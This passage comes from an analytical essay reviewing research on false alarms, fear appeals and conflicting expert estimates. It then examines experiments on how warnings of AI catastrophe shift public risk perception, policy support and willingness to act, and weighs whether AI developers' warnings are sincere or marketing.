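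Tolerance of false alarms also depends on who is harmed and who is judging. Eiser and White had suspected that people would be less forgiving of a police officer who shot an innocent man by mistake. In *The police officer's terrorist dilemma*, White, Cohrs and Göritz (2007) gave 1,153 people stories in which an officer did or did not shoot a suspected terrorist, who turned out to be armed or unarmed. Overall, people trusted officers more if they judged correctly and if they shot. People with strongly authoritarian attitudes trusted the police even after an officer had shot an unarmed man. Those with weakly authoritarian attitudes lost no trust when police failed to stop a minor attack that killed civilians. Which error people forgave depended on their political attitudes. People who disagree about AI regulation may likewise disagree about whether an unnecessary ban or an overlooked danger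 is the worse mistake.

One expert's mistake can also reduce trust in other experts. In another experiment that Eiser and White describe, a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, and participants then trusted doctors in general slightly less. A careful AI developer could likewise lose trust if a competitor overlooked a danger.

### When false alarms repeat

Those experiments tested single mistakes, but weather forecasters make the same mistake repeatedly. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurs in the area and period the warning covers. Forecasters fear a *cry wolf effect*, in which people stop responding to warnings because earlier ones were false.

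LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested for this effect with a computer game about salting a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and not salting on a night when it froze cost $6,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. An adviser who follows this rule will often raise false alarms, and on nights when the chance is only just above one in six, nearly five out of six recommendations to salt will prove unnecessary. A player who judges the adviser by how often it freezes on those nights will wrongly conclude that the advice is bad.

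PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants. Players who received nine extra false alarms, so that 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were unnecessary, were moderately less likely to follow the advice. LeClerc and Joslyn found that a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference, while very low and very high rates both led to worse decisions. Telling players the probability of frost made them more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

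A related experiment with the same game suggests why probabilities help. The researchers made the temperature forecasts less accurate. On nights when salting was the better choice, players who saw only a predicted temperature then salted less often (58% of the time, down from 63%), while those who also saw the chance of frost salted more often (72%, up from 64%). A forecast of 34 degrees looks wrong if the temperature turns out to be 30, but a 30% chance of frost doesn't look wrong whether or not frost occurs.

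Studies of real tornadoes are a harder test, but their results conflict. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. They inferred that false alarms had made people less likely to take shelter, but they did not observe how people responded to warnings.

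In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of each event, what they had done. The odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower in a county where the false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. But people seemed not to know the rate in their own county. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though the rate was above 50% in most areas. They may have learned from experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that discourages sheltering. Trainor and colleagues urged caution because most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry wolf effect.

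Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find a cry wolf effect either. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, who guessed on average that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, when the true figure was about 87%. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people had taken action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. That may be because the survey asked how frequent false alarms were, and people who hear many warnings can remember many false ones while still taking warnings seriously. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, though 38% said they would second-guess it.

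This null result is weaker evidence than the size of the survey suggests. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm, and most of the rest lived where nearly all had been. If false alarms put people off mainly as the rate rises from 40% to 70%, a comparison between 85% and 100% would miss the effect.

The studies suggest that repeated false alarms have at most a moderate effect on how the public responds to tornadoes. The effect may be larger for other kinds of alarm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the evacuation alarm in Carnation, Washington, went off by mistake so often that when the mayor drove to the evacuation site, nobody followed him. False alarms can also change the behaviour of the people who run the system. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) mentions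 that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had switched off its general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m. The rig exploded in 2010, and the silent alarm may have added to the deaths.

PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies to state the uncertainty in every warning and to explain why a false alarm happened. The road-salting experiments support the advice about uncertainty. White and Eiser's experiments support openness about mistakes, though they did not test whether an explanation still helps after many false alarms.

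### Fear with and without a remedy

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, which combined 248 samples from 127 papers, with about 27,000 people in all. On average, frightening messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour further towards the recommendation than milder messages or no message did (*d* = 0.29). Messages that included a statement that people could carry out the recommendation, or that it would work, had about twice the effect of messages that did not (0.43 compared with 0.21).

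Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no conditions under which frightening people made them less willing to do what the message recommended. This counts against Witte's prediction that fear without a believable remedy drives people into denial. However, a danger can have a remedy even when the message doesn't mention one. Smokers who see a picture of a diseased lung already know they could quit, even if the caption doesn't say so.

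A stricter test gave Witte's theory more support. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok analysed only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured behaviour. A greater threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to believe in the remedy (*d* = 0.31). Few experiments met these conditions, so the estimate is less certain than Tannenbaum's, but the analysis tests the theory more directly.

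Most fear appeals in these studies recommend something an individual can do, such as having a cancer test, whereas the remedy for extinction by AI would have to be political. The figure of 0.21 for messages without a stated remedy therefore probably overstates the effect of a warning of extinction, because it includes many dangers for which people already knew a remedy. The meta-analysis also did not cover trust in the speaker, so a message could have persuaded people while making them like its author less.

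### When experts give different estimates

People who hear an expert warn about AI usually also hear another expert dismiss the warning. In an experiment on environmental risks published in 1997, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave participants two conflicting risk estimates, one from government and one from industry. He varied which source gave the higher estimate, and in both cases people gave more weight to the higher one. If they had simply distrusted industry, they would have moved towards the government's estimate even when it was lower.

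Viscusi considered this irrational and called such decisions alarmist. If two equally reliable experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and 9 in 1,000, people should settle on about 5 in 1,000, while someone who gives three-quarters of the weight to the higher estimate will settle on 7. But people who believe that both government and industry tend to understate dangers have a reason to give more weight to whichever estimate is higher. The higher figure might also come from a study that found harm, and the lower one from a study that looked in the wrong place. The participants may therefore have been following a sensible rule even if they were wrong about this risk.

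Disagreement can also make both experts seem less credible. In experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson compared sources that contradicted each other with sources that agreed on a vague answer. People preferred the vague agreement and found the conflicting sources less credible, although the information was equivalent. This suggests that if one scientist says the chance of an AI catastrophe is near zero and another says it is 10%, the public may become more worried and trust both scientists less. Two scientists who both said "somewhere between zero and 10%" might keep more of the public's trust, but they could not honestly say this if each was confident that the other was wrong.

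### How bad news travels

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) studied how a message about a danger changes as people pass it on. They arranged 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. The articles were about nuclear energy in half of the chains and food additives in the other half. That person then wrote a message for the next person, who read it and wrote another, and so on down the chain.

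Nuclear energy was the *dread risk*, a danger that people see as uncontrollable, deadly, involuntary and catastrophic. Overall, 74% of the statements in the messages about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative as they passed along the chain, while those about additives did not, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends (*p* = 0.62). The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people pass on more negative information about a dreaded subject than that their messages become negative faster with each retelling.

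Taking part also raised people's perception of risk, by an average of 13 points out of 100 between the start and end of their turn. The increase was about the same for additives as for nuclear energy. People who received more negative messages became more worried, while those who already knew more about the subject changed their minds less.

The experiment also tested whether accurate information could repair the damage. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message. The sixth person then distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the other branch, but the message about nuclear energy was not significantly less negative. Only seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, an agency that publishes a balanced fact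 sheet after a rumour has spread should not expect readers to pass on a balanced account.

AI catastrophe fits the description of a dread risk even better than nuclear energy does. If a scientist says that disaster is unlikely but possible, and explains what would prevent it, a few retellings may reduce the message to "possible disaster". If so, the remedy, which makes a warning more persuasive, may be among the first details lost. Jagiello and Hills did not track remedies separately, but an experimenter could easily do so.

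### Warnings that nobody can check for years

In White and Eiser's experiments, participants learned immediately whether the managers had been right. The public will have to wait years to learn whether a warning about AI catastrophe was right, and until then it can judge only whether the speaker seems cautious and open. Someone who warns looks more cautious than someone who reassures, regardless of who is right. The experiments therefore suggest that alarm has an advantage over reassurance while accuracy remains unknown, even if no one suspects the speaker's motives.

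Giving a date reduces this advantage. Christiano's warning of a high risk of takeover within three years will look weaker if nothing has happened by the end of 2029, whereas there is no set time to check a warning without a date. Forecasters who name a date and a probability therefore give the public a better reason to trust them, though they also risk more ridicule.

The research on tornadoes is a poor guide to warnings of extinction. People respond to a tornado warning by going down to the basement for less than an hour, whereas a warning about AI may last for decades and heeding it may require a country to give up valuable technology. The research is more useful for small warnings that someone can check. If a developer delays a model because of a suspected fault, engineers may find out within weeks whether the fault was real. If it wasn't, the company can admit the mistake and explain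 it, and White and Eiser's evidence suggests it would probably lose little trust. Someone who has warned of extinction has no comparable opportunity to admit a false alarm.

The experiments on fear, conflicting estimates and retelling apply more directly to AI risk, because participants never learned whether the danger was real. But they answered soon after a single message, while the public has been hearing about AI catastrophe since at least 2023. Over time, people may grow used to a frightening message, or they may find it more convincing as more experts repeat it.

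## Experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

A warning about AI catastrophe can lead people to see the danger as greater, support a policy, or take action. Researchers have studied all three effects since 2023, and a warning that has one effect does not always have the others. Most of the experiments below varied the message's content rather than the speaker.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

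Critics who stress AI's present harms often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi call this the *distraction hypothesis*. They tested it in 2024 on 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. One group read five items about existential risk, another five about AI's present harms, and a third five about its benefits. A control group read nothing.

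The existential headlines probably raised perceived existential risk, but only slightly. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

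The table gives the effect of the same headlines on people's ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

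Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly significant after the correction. The one decrease, 0.42 in the second experiment, just misses significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential warnings do not distract people from immediate harms.

This conclusion is a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, so they needed a strict correction to avoid mistaking chance results for real effects. But that correction also makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect. Without the correction, the fall of 0.42 is comfortably significant.

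To show that an effect is absent, researchers have to decide how large it would need to be to matter, then check that their margin of error excludes an effect that large. The published *p*-values allow a rough version of this check. The third experiment's result for impact, +0.11, has a margin of error of about 0.3, which rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The average of the second and third experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. This rules out a fall of half a point but not a fall of a quarter of a point. Differences between the two experiments might explain their different results. Half of the people in the second were British, and each person rated only one present harm, while people in the third rated all of them.

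A more basic problem is that ratings don't capture competition for limited attention. Someone can give every danger nine out of ten, but an editor has one front page and a legislature has limited sitting days. Rankings would be a better test, because moving one danger up moves another down. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, but their conclusion rests on the ratings. Their evidence counts against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary readers care much less about bias or job losses. It is of little help in judging whether the debate over extinction has taken up time that journalists, officials and donors would otherwise have spent on present harms.

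The researchers also asked some participants about AI policies and about a petition for responsible AI development. The main article reports results only for perceived risk, so it does not show whether the more worried readers wanted different laws or were more willing to act.

### Longer warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers took a less positive view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. It was unclear whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI.

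Among the 97 people who read the warning, the change in views of AI's impact is a more reliable result than the fall in confidence in safety testing, because the researchers asked the same question about impact before and after the reading. For safety testing, they asked everyone one set of questions before and a different set after, so some of the fall may have occurred because people tend to answer the second set more gloomily. Another 718 people answered the same two sets before and after reading neutral articles about AI. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the fall came from the warning, but Hou and colleagues report only the change among the 97. The comparison would be useful because public institutes and developers both rely on testing, and people who doubt that it works have less reason to trust either.

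The researchers included the frightening articles mainly to check that a single reading could change opinions at all. Their main question was whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", would affect readers. It had little or no effect, which suggests that the substance of a warning matters more than this aspect of its style.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, people estimated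 the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both times.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. If a few people near the middle move from the first of these ranges to the second, the median rises by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

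The 29 rises against 6 falls are unlikely to be due to chance. But there was no control group, so something other than the arguments may explain part of the change. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only beforehand, and some of them may have left unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise with them included was about 4 points rather than 6. Soares also had a stake in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of the paper.

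The audience was also unusual, since people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are likely to be worried already. Before the talk, 57% of attendees put the risk at 40% or more. Because 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, agreement had little room to grow. It rose to 96%, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

The event affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. Newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, but this pattern also fits Sandman's seesaw theory, in which people without an opinion tend to accept whatever they hear. Researchers could test the two explanations by having a similar audience hear an equally capable speaker who thinks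 the danger is small. If newcomers lowered their estimates just as much, their views would depend largely on which talk they attended.

### Fear, hope and stories

Soares's talk was frightening, but a warning can also be hopeful. A master's student at the University of Oxford randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups for a dissertation. Three groups each read a different article explaining that powerful AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or they escaped control. One article dealt only with the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing.

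The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Among people who read the frightening article, 9% gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the frightening article also found it less credible than readers of the other articles found theirs, which reduced its effect on perceived risk.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, modeled on the one that approves drugs. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to believe that regulation would work, and that belief, more than any feeling of hope, may explain their higher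 support. This would fit Witte's theory that people act on a threat when they believe in the remedy.

The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. This is reasonable if people weigh costs as Price recommends, because pausing development costs more than setting up an agency. A campaigner's choice between fear and hope may therefore depend on which policy she wants.

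Readers of the frightening articles and readers of the hopeful ones were both slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. Nobody checked whether they later had those conversations.

The student measured how afraid or hopeful people felt but could not assign those feelings at random, so people who already favoured a pause may have reported more fear. The study also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the texts could have produced the results. The student acknowledged testing too many things without firm predictions. The findings are a good reason to run a larger experiment, with several articles of each kind and a separate test of whether readers believe the remedy would work.

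Stories about individuals may also make a warning stronger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Writers cannot easily tell a true story of this kind about extinction, which has not happened and would make everyone a victim. They could invent a family living through an AI takeover, but readers might then treat the danger as science fiction.

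### Why some people reject the comparison with nuclear war

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk made extinction from AI seem less remote by comparing it with pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey that year by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports a survey of a new sample, 31% of whom disagreed. Moss and Sleegers asked respondents to explain their answers, then sorted the explanations of the roughly 340 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

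| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of those who put other problems first objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others named climate change, which the statement does not mention. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% compared with 28%).

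A person could think AI is less dangerous than nuclear war and still want the government to regulate it strictly. The statement combines a claim about AI's danger with a claim about how it ranks against other dangers, so anyone who rejects the ranking has to reject the whole statement. Disagreement therefore overstates how many people dismiss the risk. Moss and Sleegers raise the possibility that comparisons provoke a backlash, but note that their data cannot confirm it. People asked to explain their disagreement may cite the comparison only because it is in the statement. A survey experiment could test this by showing half the participants the statement without its last clause, then asking everyone how worried they are about AI.

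The different objections also call for different answers. An explanation might persuade someone who thinks a programmer can always control what AI does, because that is a factual belief, but someone who puts climate change first may accept every fact about AI and still disagree. The objection that AI is not a threat yet dates from the summer of 2023, when one respondent complained that Siri could not reliably take down a text message. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so this objection is probably less convincing now. Even in 2023 it was incomplete, because a danger some years away can still need preparation now.

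### Which dangers people say would move them to act

Campaigners have a practical interest in whether to start with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each, with actions such as signing a petition in mind. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

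This method forces people to choose, which is useful because people who rate messages one at a time often rate nearly all of them highly. But it measures only how the messages compare with each other. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would lead 11. If most people find the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message could come last by a wide margin, even though the campaign would lose only one signature per 100 people by using it. It is also possible that none of the messages would lead anyone to sign, since there was no control group and the researchers did not observe what people did. They asked people to predict what would move them, which people often get wrong.

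Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One message about mental health, in which a user says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. A better sentence about extinction might likewise have raised the average for existential risk. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those on inequality or mental health, so people did not dismiss every kind of catastrophe. A weapon is easier to picture than a superintelligent machine, which may have helped those messages.

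Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction is a weak theme: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things that relate to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI. Their account of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war, weakens the first reason. They credit the film with changing public opinion and policy, and explain its success by saying that many viewers remembered the Second World War. That explanation supports the third reason, but it also implies that people will think about mass death if it seems real to them. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated existential risk higher after reading about it, so they had not simply avoided thinking about it.

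The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and others work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. They plan to mobilise people over jobs and children, then use that pressure to win audits, safety testing and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might win only parental controls for chatbots.

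Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. These details come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post by a technology entrepreneur, and from the group's own short account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*.

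These scores rank the arguments but do not measure how many more people acted after reading one than another. The share who signed the petition is a total for all participants, so it does not show whether those who read about extinction signed less often. The group also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

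The top result also suits one of Social Change Lab's donors. The group's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent supporters, and that fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. But Social Change Lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose convenient results. Extinction also came last in the American test, which used a different method and had different sponsors. The two studies' results differ more on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental damage, so the jobs message had one fewer competitor, and people in their focus groups cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

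The blog post claims that protests confirm the British result. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest march, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march. The petitioners could also succeed by stopping a single building, whereas the marchers could not expect any local decision to remove the risk of extinction. People may stay away from protests about extinction because they see nothing they can do about it, rather than because they do not care.

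Campaigners can combine themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions. It recommends starting with present problems and ending with catastrophe.

### When support for a policy does not lead to action

The best evidence on the gap between policy support and action concerns jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most of them read a statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. An optimistic version promised growth and new jobs, a pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians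 should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on Change.org.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised policy support without making people significantly more willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement also raised policy support but made people less willing to sign, perhaps because reading both sides left them less sure. People could choose among three petitions, one of which favoured AI, so signing did not always mean asking for restrictions. Even so, a poll showing that a warning has increased support for regulation is weak evidence that more people will act.

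About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so when they reached a link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to stated intentions, so the table shows effects only on what people said they would do.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy support. If the groups were of similar size, they would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect had it lasted in full, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and the German government had fallen, which may have made participants forget a short text.

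The optimistic statement reassured people and reduced their demand for intervention. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found something similar among 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. Reassurance about ordinary harms can therefore weaken policy support immediately. These experiments do not show whether reassurance about extinction would do the same, or whether people would trust the speaker less if the promised benefits did not appear.

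### Designs and findings

A dash means either that the researchers did not measure the outcome or that the account of their work used here includes no result for it.

| Study | Design | Perceived risk | Policy support | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomised experiments, 10,800 people, headlines | Existential risk up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale; mixed effects on present harms | – | – |
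| Hou and colleagues | 97 people, before and after reading, no control group for the warning | More negative view of AI's impact; less confidence in safety testing; fear of losing control unclear | – | – |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk, before and after, no control group | Mean estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% | Strong agreement that the risk is a global priority up from 73% to 85% | – |
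| Oxford dissertation | Randomised experiment, 1,200 people, one article each | Fear raised it most | All articles raised support for an agency; fear did most for a pause | Slightly more people meant to read or talk about the risks |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* | 1,794 people, before and after one story | Every story raised concern; identifiable victims raised it more | – | – |
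| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people choosing among 18 messages, no control group | – | – | Jobs and children seemed most compelling, extinction least; no behaviour observed |
| Social Change Lab | Randomised trial, 3,467 people, 11 arguments | – | – | Environment scored highest, extinction lowest |
| Battiston and colleagues | Randomised experiment, 11,418 people, statements about jobs | No significant change in how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology | Pessimism raised it by 6.7 points; no difference found two months later | Pessimism had no significant effect; optimism and balance lowered it |
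| Brodeur and colleagues | Randomised experiment, 2,142 people, messages about the environment | Positive messages made people more optimistic about AI's environmental impact | Positive messages lowered support for regulation | – |

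## Who is believed when the subject is AI risk

Most experiments on AI catastrophe varied the message but not the speaker, so they cannot show whether a developer gains or loses credibility by warning about its own product. In the updating example, the effect on the developer's credibility depended on whether the warning harmed its interests or brought it welcome attention.

### Two readings of a developer's warning

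On one reading, a developer's warning is credible because it goes against the company's interest. It may drive away customers and lead legislators to write rules, so an executive who accepts those risks probably believes what he says. The risks seem to be real. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports that several AI chief executives privately fear that hostility to AI could grow into a movement to ban it by 2028. A month later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*. However, many of the statements that caused this worry were about jobs, and talking about extinction may have different consequences for executives.

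On the other reading, the warning serves to promote the technology. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, quoted by Price, called talk of extinction "a magician's sleight of hand" that hides the harms AI already does. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Rules can also benefit the firms that ask for them. If testing and paperwork for an advanced model cost $20 million a year, a developer worth hundreds of billions could easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close.

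In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender complained that companies support their warnings with their own research, which outsiders cannot check because the companies keep the data secret. They also wrote that language models cannot reason, a claim that looks much weaker now. Their complaint about secrecy still holds, because outsiders have trouble telling a warning from an advertisement when only the speaker can see the evidence.

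*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares warnings about existential risk with the tactics of older industries. Cigarette makers met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. The nuclear industry always played down the chance or size of an accident. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead point to future dangers so large that present ones look small. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some of their executives called for a moratorium on new language models and then ignored it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and praised voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says that within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

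The order of events does not show that the warnings caused the retreat. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and limit systemic risks, a duty missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. If the companies hoped that talk of extinction would ward off regulation, they partly failed. Experiments on ordinary readers also give the theory little support. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about existential risk distract people from present harms, and Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement about jobs raised demand for political intervention.

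Another difficulty for the marketing reading is that most of the industry does not issue such warnings. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that the typical chief executive of a large technology firm says AI will do enormous good and its risks are manageable. According to a summary of the essay, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warn of extinction, while those of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia dismiss or minimise the risk. Nvidia would gain as much as anyone if people believed AI was immensely powerful, so if warnings of doom helped sell chips, one would expect Nvidia to issue them. A defender of the marketing reading could answer that only the smaller specialist firms need the publicity.

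Warnings that executives gave before they had a product are harder to explain as marketing. In February 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This does not prove that he was sincere, since a founder also has to attract donors and staff.

The two readings may both be right about different audiences. Axios suggests that portraying AI as dangerous appeals to investors, because it implies that only a few companies can build it safely, but puts off consumers. Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the most outspoken about the dangers, raised $30 billion in February 2026. The same warning could therefore lose a developer customers while attracting investors. To judge whether it went against the speaker's interest, a listener would have to know which effect was larger, which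 even the executives may not know.

### Does a motive settle anything?

Price says that anyone who has to act on a warning will also hear attacks on the character and motives of the people giving it. A well-designed procedure, he says, filters these out unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

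Comparing AI executives to Boisjoly flatters them. He told his superiors not to launch, which could only hurt him, whereas an AI developer typically warns about a system and then releases it. Price's exception also applies broadly to AI, because the speaker's motive is much of the evidence a layperson has.

Still, a warning made worthless as evidence by a bad motive is not evidence of safety. If an executive would say the same thing whether or not the danger were real, the listener should keep her earlier view and ask what people with less to gain think. Price names Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as one of the leading scientists who are worried, and interpreting executives' warnings as marketing gives no reason to discount his. *Nature*'s editors showed at most that one group of people giving warnings was unreliable.

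### Arguing against one's own interest

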